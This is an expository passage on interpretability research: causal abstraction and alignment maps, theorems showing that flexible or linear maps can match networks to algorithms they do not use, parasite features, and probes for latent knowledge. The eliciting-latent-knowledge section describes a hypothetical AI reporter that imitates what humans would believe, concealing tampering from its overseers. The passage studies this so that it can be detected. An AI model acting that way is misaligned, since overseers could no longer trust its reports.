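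The mixture gives "yes", although neither input does on its own. The circuit also gives "yes" if we copy its first check from run 2 into run 1, because both checks are then "different" and so agree. The circuit is a causal abstraction of the network because the two match in this way for every pair of inputs and for either check.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) shows that every match of this kind combines three operations: ignoring some neurons, merging several neurons into one variable, and merging several values into one. Here we ignore the second hidden layer, merge the first layer's neurons in pairs, and treat (0, 1) and (1, 0) as the same value, "different".

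We can write the condition in nearly the same form as Flint's. Let N_i be the network under an intervention i, A_j the algorithm under the matching intervention j, and g the grouping. Then

g(N_i(x)) = A_j(g(x))

for every input x and every intervention under consideration. Flint's equation covers only what happens when nobody interferes. This one also covers what happens when someone replaces one part and leaves the others alone, which is close to what Chalmers required of combinatorial-state automata.

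### Re-describing the activations

Training seldom gives each variable its own neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a network that should output "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. Its two neurons hold mixtures of the inputs:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂.

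The output is "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. For the input 0, 1, the sum is −0.34 + 0.94 = 0.60, so the output is "false". For the input 1, 1, the sum is 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88, so the output is "true".

If the first neuron stands for the first input, copying its value from the run on 1, 1 into the run on 0, 1 should make the output "true". But the neurons then hold 0.60 and 0.94, which add up to only 1.54, and the output is still "false".

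The network's weights in effect rotate the inputs by 20 degrees. Rotating the activations back gives two numbers equal to the original inputs. We can then replace the first number with 1 and rotate forward again. The neurons now hold 0.60 and 1.28, and the network correctly outputs "true".

The backward rotation is an *alignment map*, an invertible function that re-describes a network's activations so that we can match parts of them to an algorithm's variables. To intervene with an alignment map φ, we apply it to the activations from both runs, copy the chosen entries from one run to the other, and apply the inverse φ⁻¹ to get back to ordinary activations.

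Researchers usually find the map by training it, leaving the network unchanged and adjusting the map until swaps have the same effects in the network as in the algorithm. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. On a harder version of the four-input task, Geiger and colleagues used rotations to reach 100% in a trained network's first layer, while a search through groups of plain neurons reached 60%.

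They also tested whether rotations alone could produce good scores. They searched for rotations that would make untrained networks, which could only guess, match the algorithm. In small networks the score stayed at the 50% expected from guessing. It rose only when the hidden layer was far larger than the 16 numbers in the input. They concluded that the method can't construct entirely new behavior from random structure, but they tested this only for rotations.

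### A theorem about unrestricted maps

Sutter and colleagues asked what happens if an alignment map can be any invertible function. They proved that every algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts and digital images.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
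- In every layer, each possible output has some activations that would lead to it.
- The network has room for the algorithm. Each variable can have its own neuron, in layers that follow the order of the algorithm's steps, and every layer that the network computes has at least one neuron to spare.
- The network already solves the task, giving the right output for every input.

The last assumption limits what "every algorithm" means. The theorem implies that a network that translates French matches every possible algorithm that produces the same translations, not that it also plays chess. This resembles Putnam's result for objects with physical inputs and outputs, but the theorem covers every input and every swap of values between inputs, while his mapping covers a single run.

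The theorem needs the second assumption because an alignment map, like any grouping, can't restore information that a layer has lost. Sutter and colleagues proved that before training, transformers, the networks behind most language models, meet this assumption with probability 1 if their activations are exact real numbers. The third assumption can fail for language models with large vocabularies, although it seems to hold in practice.

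### How the proof works

The four-input task has 16 possible inputs, which we can number by reading them as binary. The input 1, 1, 0, 1 becomes 13, and 0, 1, 0, 0 becomes 4. If a layer of the network has three neurons, we can choose an alignment map that turns the activations for input 13 into the list [13, 13, 13], those for input 4 into [4, 4, 4], and so on. Such a map exists because no two inputs produce the same activations.

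We then declare that the first entry stands for "the first two are the same" and the second for "the last two are the same", and we leave the third unused. Each entry identifies the whole input, so we can work out either fact from any entry.

If we copy the first entry from input 4 into the run on input 13, we get [4, 13, 13]. No input produces this list in an ordinary run, so we can choose which activations the inverse map sends it to. The members of the first pair differ in input 4, as do those of the last pair in input 13, so the circuit's two checks would agree and the output should be "yes". We therefore map [4, 13, 13] to activations that no input produces and that make the rest of the network output "yes".

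We can deal with each of the other 4,079 mixed lists in the same way. Every swap will then have exactly the effect that the circuit predicts. Nothing in this procedure depends on the circuit, so it works equally well for another algorithm that gives the same outputs.

With infinitely many inputs, we need infinitely many unused activations. There are always enough, because the inputs and swaps are countable and the real numbers are uncountable. If the algorithm has variables in several layers, the proof repeats the construction one layer at a time.

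By Aaronson's test, the mapping performs the computation, because we have to run the algorithm on each mixed list before we can decide where to send it. Requiring separate parts doesn't rule out this construction, because each entry of the list records everything. The same is true of the fake implementations that Chalmers thought would outgrow the universe, but here the entries don't need to grow, since a real number has unlimited digits. Computers store activations with limited precision, so the theorem applies exactly only to an idealized network.

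Sutter and colleagues describe the construction as a form of extreme overfitting, meaning that the map memorizes particular cases. The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could find it by training on examples, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train such maps.

### Maps for untrained networks

Their maps were *reversible networks*, neural networks built so that we can always recover the input from the output. Adding more or larger layers makes such a map more flexible.

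In the first experiment, small networks decided whether two pairs of items had the same relation, as in the circuit, but each item was a list of four numbers. The networks had three layers of 16 neurons. Sutter and colleagues trained the maps on 1.28 million swaps and tested them on 10,000 others. For the algorithm that checks both pairs separately, the maps scored close to 100% in every layer of the trained networks. On untrained networks, whose answers were no better than chance, the most flexible maps still scored over 80%. The earlier check with rotations had suggested this couldn't happen in small networks.

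The second experiment used Pythia, a family of language models that researchers can study at many stages of training. The models had to complete texts such as "Ana and Ben found a map. Ben gave it to", where the right answer is "Ana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. If the giver was named first, the algorithm answers with the second name, and otherwise with the first. Copying the variable's value into this example from a text where the giver was named first should therefore change the answer to "Ben".

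Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned this task. The models with 31 million and 70 million did not, but Sutter and colleagues could still align the algorithm with them. They also found near-perfect maps for untrained models of every size. The small models were harder to align after training than before it, perhaps because training had made the information in their activations harder to access.

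The largest model began to learn the task at around step 3,000 of training, but a map with eight layers scored close to 100% at every stage, even before the first step. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect scores only later in training. A researcher who used only the eight-layer map could not tell when the model learned the task.

These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. Without an intervention, an untrained model usually gets the name wrong, and no alignment map can change that. But when we swap a variable, the activations pass through the map and back before the model continues, so the map can send them to activations that happen to produce the right name. This is presumably how the score can exceed the model's own accuracy.

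A perfect score on the swap test isn't enough for causal abstraction. Under the definition that Sutter and colleagues use, an algorithm and a network must also give the same outputs when nobody intervenes. An untrained Pythia model doesn't give the same outputs as the algorithm for choosing names, so the algorithm isn't an abstraction of the model, even if every swap has the right effect.

### Two rival algorithms

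In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained a network to use a particular algorithm, so they knew which one it used. The task has three pairs of items, and the answer is "yes" if the middle pair matches and at least one of the other two does. One algorithm checks whether the first and middle pairs both match and whether the middle and last pairs both match, and answers "yes" if either check succeeds. The other checks whether the middle pair matches and whether the first or last pair matches, and answers "yes" if both checks succeed. The two algorithms always give the same answer but compute different intermediate results.

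They trained one network to store the first algorithm's two checks in its second layer. When they intervened on neurons there directly or used a linear map, the first algorithm scored perfectly and the other scored about 75%. This difference almost disappeared when they used a reversible network as the map. When they trained a network on the other algorithm instead, the algorithm used in training again scored higher under simple maps, with the first at about 65%, but both scored perfectly with a reversible network.

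This result is harder to dismiss than the ones for untrained models. We could exclude the untrained models by requiring that a network solve the task. Both of these networks solved theirs more than 99.9% of the time. One algorithm was right for each network, but we couldn't use the flexible map to identify it.

### Where the maps failed

One algorithm for the four-item task could not be matched to trained networks. Its score stayed at about 50% whether the map was simple or flexible. This algorithm only copies the first item into its internal variable and does all the comparing in the last step.

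The theorem suggests that a suitable map should exist if the activations still identify the first item, and they seem to. Sutter and colleagues examined 1.28 million inputs and found no two with the same activations. But the networks had kept the first item's identity only in tiny differences between activations. In the third layer, the closest pairs of inputs with the same answer were about 0.0003 apart, compared with about 0.09 for pairs with different answers.

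The map never scored above 55%, even on the 1.28 million swaps used to train it. A map trained on only 1,000 swaps scored over 99% on them, probably because the map was large enough to memorize a thousand cases but not a million.

In the main Pythia experiment, the map was tested on new sentences that reused names from its training. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, they could also no longer find a working map for the untrained model with 410 million parameters. For the trained model, a reversible network used as the map still scored perfectly. The map for the untrained model had apparently learned something about particular names, whereas the map for the trained model could rely on a distinction that the model makes for any name.

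They also tried five other versions of this model, each trained from a different random starting point. One never learned the task. Another learned it, but no map they trained could align it with the algorithm. They suspect that a map exists and their search failed to find it. In another case, training a map made little progress for thousands of steps and then suddenly succeeded, so a failed search is only weak evidence that no map exists.

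### Does a match explain anything?

Geiger, Harding and Icard read the theorem as a stronger form of the triviality arguments by Putnam and Searle. On their account, a system implements an algorithm if we can re-describe the system and then group its variables so that the algorithm is a causal abstraction of it. They leave open which re-descriptions to allow. If we allow all of them, every network that meets the theorem's assumptions implements every algorithm for its task. They are inclined to accept this as a minimal notion of implementation.

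The paper illustrates this with a second circuit. One part checks whether the first two inputs are the same, but nothing uses the result. Another part computes the final answer from all four inputs in a single step. No part checks whether the last two inputs are the same. But we can define a new variable that is 1 when the unused check and the final answer agree, which happens exactly when the last two inputs are the same. With this variable, the second circuit becomes a redescription of the first.

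Intervening on the re-described circuit is awkward. To set "the first two are the same" to "no", we have to change the unused check and also rewire the part that calculates the answer, so that it depends only on whether the last two inputs differ. After these changes, though, the output is exactly what the first circuit predicts.

Geiger, Harding and Icard hold that a causal explanation should let us work out what would happen if things were different and how to control the system. They see nothing wrong with such a match by that standard, because it lets us change one variable while leaving the others alone. They even suggest that the theorem's proof could serve as a recipe for controlling a network. This seems to overstate how useful the proof is, because building the map requires us to choose activations that give the output we want. We could have produced that output without mentioning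 the algorithm.

They do deny that every true claim of implementation explains something. We usually want to know what a system will do with new inputs or after more training, as well as understand the behavior we have already seen, and the task itself often has no clear limits. For example, suppose a child can tell whether two shapes are related in the same way as two faces. If the child does this by comparing the items in each pair and then comparing the results, we would expect success with pairs of arrows too, as long as the child can tell up from down. If the child fails with arrows, we would conclude that the original test hadn't shown the ability we thought it had.

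A match supports this kind of prediction only if new inputs affect the right internal variable. Geiger, Harding and Icard think this is unlikely if the match relies on variables that are foreign to how the system works. The experiment with new names supports their view, since only the trained model's match carried over to those names.

They describe the other experiments less accurately, writing that the mappings "could not even be learned" with multi-layered reversible networks. This is true of the algorithm that copies the first item, but not of the main results for untrained networks. We therefore can't rely on misleading maps being hard to find.

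Prediction also doesn't decide between the two rival algorithms. Both scored almost perfectly on the same network, even though the test used new random items. More examples of the task wouldn't help, because the algorithms give the same answer to all of them. We would need a prediction on which they differ, such as how the network behaves after further training. For example, a network that already checks whether the first or last pair matches might learn to report the result faster than one that doesn't.

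## Do simple mappings remove the problem for neural networks?

The maps that matched algorithms to untrained networks were neural networks, flexible enough to treat particular activations as special cases. The natural fix is to allow only *linear* alignment maps, which add up activations with fixed weights, or the narrower class of rotations. Like the philosophers' rule that only similar states may share a group, this restriction excludes mappings that look contrived. Researchers usually justify it with the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that a network stores each piece of information along a *direction*, meaning a particular weighted sum of its activations.

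The 2025 experiments that made flexible maps look unreliable also give some support to this remedy. Sutter and colleagues followed the Pythia model with 410 million parameters through training and found that the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy on the name task. Linear maps came close to 100% only in the fully trained model, whereas the eight-layer map had scored that well from the start. In the trained networks that compared two pairs of items, the accuracy of linear maps fell substantially in the third layer, while the flexible maps did almost perfectly in all three, so only the linear maps could show where the results of the comparisons were easy to extract.

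These results drew Sutter and colleagues to the linear representation hypothesis, but the researchers couldn't turn their intuition into a formal argument. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network itself, so even a linear map may partly learn the task. Evidence is also growing that networks store some information nonlinearly, which a linear map would miss.

### A neuron that does nothing

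Linear maps can also find things that aren't there. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) begins with a thought experiment about an ordinary English language model. The model chooses "is" after "the key" and "are" after "the keys", so we can assume that some layer has a direction that controls whether the verb is singular or plural. We copy the model and add one neuron to that layer. The neuron holds −1 if the subject of the sentence is masculine and 1 if it is feminine, and no other part of the model reads it. The copy therefore gives the same output as the original for every text.

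To see what a map can do with this neuron, suppose the number direction has a value of −0.5 for singular subjects and 0.5 for plural ones, and the model chooses a plural verb whenever the value is above 0. If we use a direction halfway between gender and number, we add their two values, and the total is −1.5 for "man" and 0.5 for "woman". Copying the total from "woman" into a sentence about a man raises that sentence's total by 2. The direction is tilted equally toward gender and number, so each value rises by 1.

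| | Gender | Number | Verb |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "man" | −1 | −0.5 | is |
| "woman" | 1 | −0.5 | is |
| "man", with the total from "woman" | 0 | 0.5 | are |
| "woman", with the total from "man" | 0 | −1.5 | is |

The model now writes "are" after "man". Someone who saw only the results of such swaps would conclude that the model uses the subject's gender to decide whether to make the verb plural. Sutter and colleagues call this a *parasite feature*. The map has linked two unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs and one that steers the output.

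### When a linear map can find a parasite

If we swap a single value under a linear map, the new activations are

h_new = h + [r · (h′ − h)] w.

Here h is the list of activations we change, and h′ is the list from the other input. The map reads the difference between them along direction r and writes the change along w. The only constraint is that r · w = 1.

A rotation has to read and write along the same direction, so in the example a swap can change the number value by at most 1, half the distance between the two genders. If singular subjects had a number value of −2, no rotation could use gender to produce a plural verb. Other linear maps could, because they can read gender alone and change the number value by any amount.

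Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists under three conditions:

- One direction separates two kinds of input, such as sentences about men and sentences about women, with a gap between them.
- Another direction steers the output, so that pushing the activations far enough one way always gives one answer, and far enough the other way always gives the other.
- Inputs of the same kind are close enough together, compared with the gap, for a single amount of amplification to work. It must carry every swap between kinds past the steering threshold without letting any swap within a kind cross it.

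The two directions can be unrelated. A second theorem gives stricter conditions under which a rotation is enough. The gap between the kinds must then be larger, because a rotation can't amplify the difference.

These theorems are weaker than the one for unrestricted maps. A linear map can't match a network to every algorithm for its task, since the network must already separate the right inputs and have a suitable steering direction. But the conditions don't favor pairs of directions that the network really connects.

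The proof also counts a swap within a kind as correct if it leaves the output unchanged. This is right only if the model already gives the algorithm's answer without any swaps, but an English model doesn't write "are" after "woman". We could exclude the gender example by requiring the model and the algorithm to agree without swaps, as the full definition of causal abstraction does. This requirement wouldn't exclude a parasite in a task that the model can do.

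### Gender and the carry digit

Sutter and colleagues looked for parasites in both kinds of task. Each map they used rotates all the activations and then applies a linear transformation to two of the resulting values, so it is only slightly more flexible than a rotation.

The first task used the nonsense rule from the thought experiment, that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. They trained the maps on 400 pairs of sentences and tested them on 50 others. In the billion-parameter model Pythia-1b, swapping the value the map had found strongly shifted the odds between singular and plural verbs, as the nonsense rule predicts. Pure rotations had a weaker and less consistent effect. In GPT2-Medium, rotations did about as well as the freer maps, and in its best layer each kind of map shifted the odds roughly 12-fold.

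The second task was adding two-digit numbers. To add 27 and 64 on paper, we add 7 and 4 to get 11, write down 1 and carry 1 to the tens column. Adding 18 and 11 involves no carry. If the language model Llama-3.1-8B has an internal variable for the carry, copying its value from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the model's answer from 91 to 81.

Finding the carry was a more serious test, because a published benchmark for interpretability methods had proposed it as a variable the model might use. The model solves over 99% of such problems, but earlier researchers couldn't find the carry with rotations. Swapping the value found with the freer maps usually had the right effect, even on problems outside the training set.

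The same kind of map could also make the carry change the answer by any number from 1 to 9, with at least 96.6% accuracy. For example, removing the carry from 27 + 64 could give 88 instead of 91. A carry is worth ten, so no ordinary method of addition would use it to change a sum by three. Finding a map that makes the carry change the sum by ten is therefore much less impressive than it might have seemed.

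To see how the swaps worked, Sutter and colleagues moved the activations of test prompts to points throughout the map's two-dimensional space and recorded how the output changed. In both tasks, one diagonal separated the two kinds of input, and the other separated the regions that gave different outputs. As a control, they trained the same kind of map on genuine subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1b. Singular and plural subjects then each lay in the region that gives the matching verb form, so a single direction could both separate the inputs and steer the output.

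They also removed the two dimensions they had found for the carry and asked the model to add as usual.

| What they removed | Accuracy on addition |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 99.1% |
| The two dimensions found for the carry | 98.8% |
| Two random dimensions, averaged over ten trials | 99.12% |

The model could therefore add almost as well without the supposed carry variable. Sutter and colleagues caution that language models can compensate for missing parts, so a small drop in accuracy is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model wasn't using those dimensions. The drop was also somewhat larger than random removals usually caused, since accuracy varied by only about 0.13 points across those removals. This test couldn't be run on the nonsense rule, because the model doesn't follow that rule.

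Finding a parasite also does not show that the model has no carry variable. As Sutter and colleagues note, the model could store the real one nonlinearly, in a form their maps would not find.

### An earlier illusion

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) had already described a related problem. Its simplest example is a network that outputs whatever number it receives. For an input x, the network's three hidden neurons hold x, 0 and x, and the output is twice the second neuron plus the third. The first neuron is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, since it could change the output but is always 0. The third carries the number to the output.

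Suppose we run the network on 1 and swap in a value from a run on 5. If we swap the third neuron, the output becomes 5, as it should. But the output also becomes 5 if we swap the value along a direction halfway between the first two neurons. The hidden values change from 1, 0, 1 to 3, 2, 1, and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This works because the disconnected first neuron has different values on the two inputs, and the swap uses that difference to change the dormant second neuron, which affects the output.

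They then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, on the task of choosing the right name in sentences like "Ben gave it to". They trained one direction in a block of neurons that earlier research had found to contribute little to this task. They trained another in the *residual stream*, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to. The table shows the average reduction in the model's preference for the right name after a swap. A figure above 100% means the average preference reversed.

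| What they swapped | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direction in the block of neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The first direction lost most of its effect without the part that later steps can't read. Swapping the whole block slightly strengthened the preference for the right name. The second direction worked well either way. Makelov and colleagues concluded that swaps along the first direction activate a dormant pathway instead of revealing one that the model uses. They found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers.

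Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected to calling this an illusion. They had developed the method of searching for rotations, and they would count a direction that changes 4% of answers as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several parts of a model often contribute to the same task, so a part that shifts the preference by half can matter even if it seldom changes the answer on its own.

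Wu and colleagues also argued that the test for illusions rejects genuine directions. In the small network, they removed the disconnected part of the third neuron's direction and found that a swap from 5 into 1 gave only 1.8. But they used the shortened direction left over, whereas the swapping formula in the original paper uses directions of length 1. If we restore the length to 1, the output is 5 and the genuine direction passes the test.

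This doesn't fix the example, because the halfway direction then passes the test too. Only one direction in this network's hidden layer affects the output, so removing the disconnected part of either direction leaves the same direction. Makelov and colleagues had already called the distinction between the three neurons artificial, since a rotation can make the halfway direction play the third neuron's role. Their case therefore depends on GPT-2, where the same test gave very different results for the two directions.

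Wu and colleagues made a more practical criticism of another experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues used a swap to make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Each direction was trained on a single pair of facts, so it shows only that we can make the model repeat the other answer. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend training on many examples and testing on new ones.

Parasite features are harder to dismiss. The swaps for the carry nearly always worked on new problems, so they can't be called a failure to find anything. The direction that separates the inputs doesn't have to be disconnected, and may hold information that the model uses for something else. The steering direction doesn't have to be dormant either. Wu and colleagues are probably right that genuine information often lies partly along directions that don't affect the next step, but this wouldn't explain why a carry could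 change a sum by three.

### Many algorithms in one small network

We could use an even stricter rule that matches each variable to ordinary neurons without mixing them. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether this gives a unique answer. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to check every group of neurons.

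Several algorithms compute XOR. One checks whether at least one input is 1, checks whether both are, and answers 1 if only the first check succeeds. Another checks whether only the first input is 1, checks whether only the second is, and answers 1 if either check succeeds. The two algorithms have different intermediate results, so we might hope to find out which one a network uses.

Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms for XOR, and both matched the trained network perfectly under swaps, each in several places. They then started from the network instead, looking for parts that compute XOR by themselves. They found many, and could interpret each as more than one arrangement of logic gates.

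The network does compute XOR, but we can't tell from the tests which of several accounts of how it does so is correct. This differs from the problem of parasites, which link directions that have no causal connection. Méloux and colleagues suggest that we could accept any account that lets us predict or control the network. If we want a single true account, we would need stricter criteria or several kinds of evidence.

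Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, agree that matching an algorithm is necessary but not enough. They test whether two networks use the same algorithm without identifying the algorithm. They make variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect the task, then compare activations using linear transformations. If a network's activations are as similar to those of the other network as to those of its own variants, they conclude that both use the same algorithm.

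The networks tested were built to detect whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four of the algorithms sorted the numbers and two counted them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between sorting and counting networks was only 0.01, while networks with the same algorithm scored high. This is encouraging, but the comparison again assumes that linear transformations capture what matters. It also requires knowing which parts of a network don't affect the task, and the XOR experiments suggest there may be more than one way to decide which parts those are.

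### Which other tests help?

Testing on new inputs is a good way to catch a map that has memorized its training examples. For instance, the flexible map for the untrained Pythia model failed on new names. But testing on new inputs doesn't reliably catch parasites, because a direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects may work just as well for nouns that weren't in the training set.

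Sutter and colleagues found a parasite that passed this test. They gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" and asked whether the sentiment was positive or negative. The answer should depend on the adjectives, but they trained a map to link entertainment with "positive" and food with "negative". They trained it on sentences with nouns such as "movie" and "dinner", then tested it on sentences with "concert", "breakfast" and new adjectives. Swapping between the two topics still shifted the odds toward the intended label 37-fold on average. The illusory direction in GPT-2 also kept its effect on sentences with new names, places and objects.

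We could also require that a swap leave the network in a state it could reach without intervention. Sutter and colleagues connect this idea with work by Grant and colleagues on *divergent representations*, directions that are inactive in normal use but become active when someone intervenes. The test works well on the illusion in the small network, where the swap sets the dormant neuron to 2 although every input leaves it at 0.

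A parasite can be harder to catch this way, because its steering direction may be one the model normally uses. In the example with the gender neuron, a linear map could read gender alone and write half as much change in number as in gender. Swapping from "woman" into "man" would then give a gender of 1 and a number of 0.5, which are the values for a feminine plural subject such as "women". The opposite swap would give a number of −1.5, which no sentence in the example produces, so a careful tester could still notice something odd. But real activations vary much more, and the line between normal and abnormal states is less clear.

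Removing a feature tests more directly whether the network needs it to do its task. This test gave the clearest sign of a problem with the carry, but it can also reject features that a network does use. If a network keeps two copies of a fact and reads both, removing one may have no effect. Combining removal with a swap test is therefore safer than relying on either alone, though a genuine feature with a backup copy could still be mistaken for a parasite.

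We can also test whether a feature helps us predict what a network will do when we don't interfere with it. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict whether language models would answer correctly in tasks such as manipulating symbols, recalling facts and following instructions. One of their methods checks whether the important internal variables are present on a given input, and the other predicts from the values of those variables. Both did well on familiar kinds of input, and on unfamiliar kinds they did better than methods that ignore the features' causal role.

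This is useful evidence that causal analysis can find something real, because there is no obvious reason why a map that merely forced the right outputs would predict a model's mistakes on new inputs. But a parasite might pass this test too. If a model made more mistakes on sums with a carry, a direction that separated those sums from the others would help predict its mistakes, even if the model didn't use that direction to add. To rule this out, we would have to compare the direction's predictions with those of a simple rule based only on the digits.

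## What follows for saying what a neural network knows?

Someone has to propose an algorithm before we can match a network to it. We can also start from a question, such as whether a statement is true, and train a reader to find the answer in the network's activations. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains how this could go wrong, using the example of an AI system that guards a diamond.

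The diamond is in a vault with a camera and a complicated security system. A trained network, the *predictor*, takes the footage so far and a planned series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then looks for plans whose predicted footage looks good to people. Many plans are too complicated for people to follow, and in some of them the diamond looks safe on camera only because someone has swapped it for a fake or tampered with the camera. The predictor presumably has to take the swap or the tampering into account to predict this footage correctly. Getting that information out of the predictor is the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*.

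The obvious approach is to train a *reporter*, an added part that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer and hope it also answers correctly in cases they can't judge.

Two different reporters would do equally well in training. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's description of the situation into human terms. For example, if the predictor records what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault. A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the plan and the footage. The two agree on every simple case, but if there is hidden tampering, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes". If people made mistakes in the training answers, training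 would favor the simulator, because the simulator would copy those mistakes.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state, since a human simulator gives the same answer for a real diamond and a convincing fake. But a reporter could also get this reward by varying its answers at random.

### When the reporter does the work

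A reporter maps a network's states to answers, so the triviality arguments apply to it. If we allow any mapping, the reporter could contain its own model of cameras and thieves and use it to work out where the diamond is, as long as the predictor's state identifies the footage and the plan. Its answers could then be correct even if the predictor were untrained.

The same is true of ordinary facts. Sutter and colleagues proved that untrained transformers almost always give different sentences different activations, so a reporter could recover the sentence from the activations and look it up in an encyclopedia. "The network knew that Paris is in France" would then be true of every network with this property, including those with random weights.

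A reporter, like any grouping, can't add information that the state lacks. But many questions can be answered from the input and some general knowledge, and the reporter can supply that knowledge.

The flexible maps that matched untrained Pythia models to an algorithm for choosing names are an extreme case of a map supplying the answer itself, but small probes can also supply part of it. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to read from a language model's activations whether a statement was true, and reported high accuracy. Their statements included no negations. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) recounts that adding sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" to a set of common facts reduced accuracy from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences.

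For example, suppose a probe detects only whether a statement pairs a city with the right country. It would respond the same way to "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is not the capital of France", although only the first is true. Without negations in the data, we couldn't distinguish this probe from one that detects truth. The network would have represented only the match, and the people who chose the sentences would have supplied the step from "these match" to "this is true".

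### Looking for consistency

People also can't label examples when they can't tell what is true, which is when a reporter would be most useful. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) therefore tried to find truth without labels, using the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

Their method takes a list of yes-or-no questions and writes out both answers to each, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The language model processes both texts. The method then subtracts the average activations over all "Yes" texts from the activations for each one, and does the same for the "No" texts, so that a probe can't simply detect the last word. A linear probe then gives each text a number between 0 and 1, which is supposed to be the probability that the text is true.

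Let p₊ be the number for the "Yes" text and p₋ the number for the "No" text. Training adjusts the probe to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

L = [p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would satisfy this, so the second term pushes the probe toward confident answers, where one of the probabilities is near 0.

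| p₊ ("Yes") | p₋ ("No") | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Exchanging the two probabilities leaves the loss unchanged. A probe that gives 1 to every true text and 0 to every false one therefore has the same loss as a probe that does the opposite, and someone has to decide which output means "true". Burns and colleagues tried both labelings against the known answers and kept the more accurate one. They add that conjunctions could in principle decide this without labels. "A and B" is true only if both parts are true, and this rule fails if we exchange "true" and "false". But conjunctions help only if the probe already separates truth from falsehood.

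Averaged over ten sets of questions and five models, the method answered 71.2% of questions correctly. The models' own answers, corrected for bias toward one answer, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with the correct labels reached 83.7%.

In another test, the prompt began with several wrongly answered questions. The accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model's activations seem to retain knowledge even when its answers are wrong. However, starting the prompt with correct answers affected models in much the same way, so the unfamiliar format may have confused the model rather than led it to imitate mistakes.

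### Any yes-or-no feature is consistent

The method assumes that few features other than truth have this consistency. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every yes-or-no feature of the questions has this consistency.

Let h be any rule that assigns 1 or 0 to each question. We choose a probe with p₊ = h and p₋ = 1 − h. The two terms of the loss are then

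[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0 and min(h, 1 − h)² = 0,

because either h or 1 − h is always 0. The loss is zero, the lowest possible value, whatever h is.

For example, let h be 1 if a question has an even number of letters and 0 otherwise. "Are cats mammals?" has 14 letters and "Are bats birds?" has 12, so the probe outputs "yes" for both with complete confidence. It is wrong about bats but perfectly consistent. The loss only compares the two answers to the same question, so we can choose the answer to each question separately. With 1,000 questions, 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sets of answers have zero loss, and only one of them is entirely correct.

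A second theorem covers imperfect probes. We can reverse a probe's answer to a question by replacing each of its two probabilities with 1 minus that probability, so that 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The sum is still 0.1 away from 1. The original confidence term changes, because it rewards probabilities near 0 but not those near 1. Farquhar and colleagues saw no reason for this bias and corrected it, and with the corrected term, reversing an answer doesn't change the loss. So for any probe the method finds, another probe has the same loss and gives whatever answers we choose.

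These proofs show only that suitable probes exist, a limit they share with the theorem about alignment maps. A linear probe may be unable to count letters from a model's activations, and training may never find a probe that can. Whether the method finds truth in practice depends on which features training finds most easily.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

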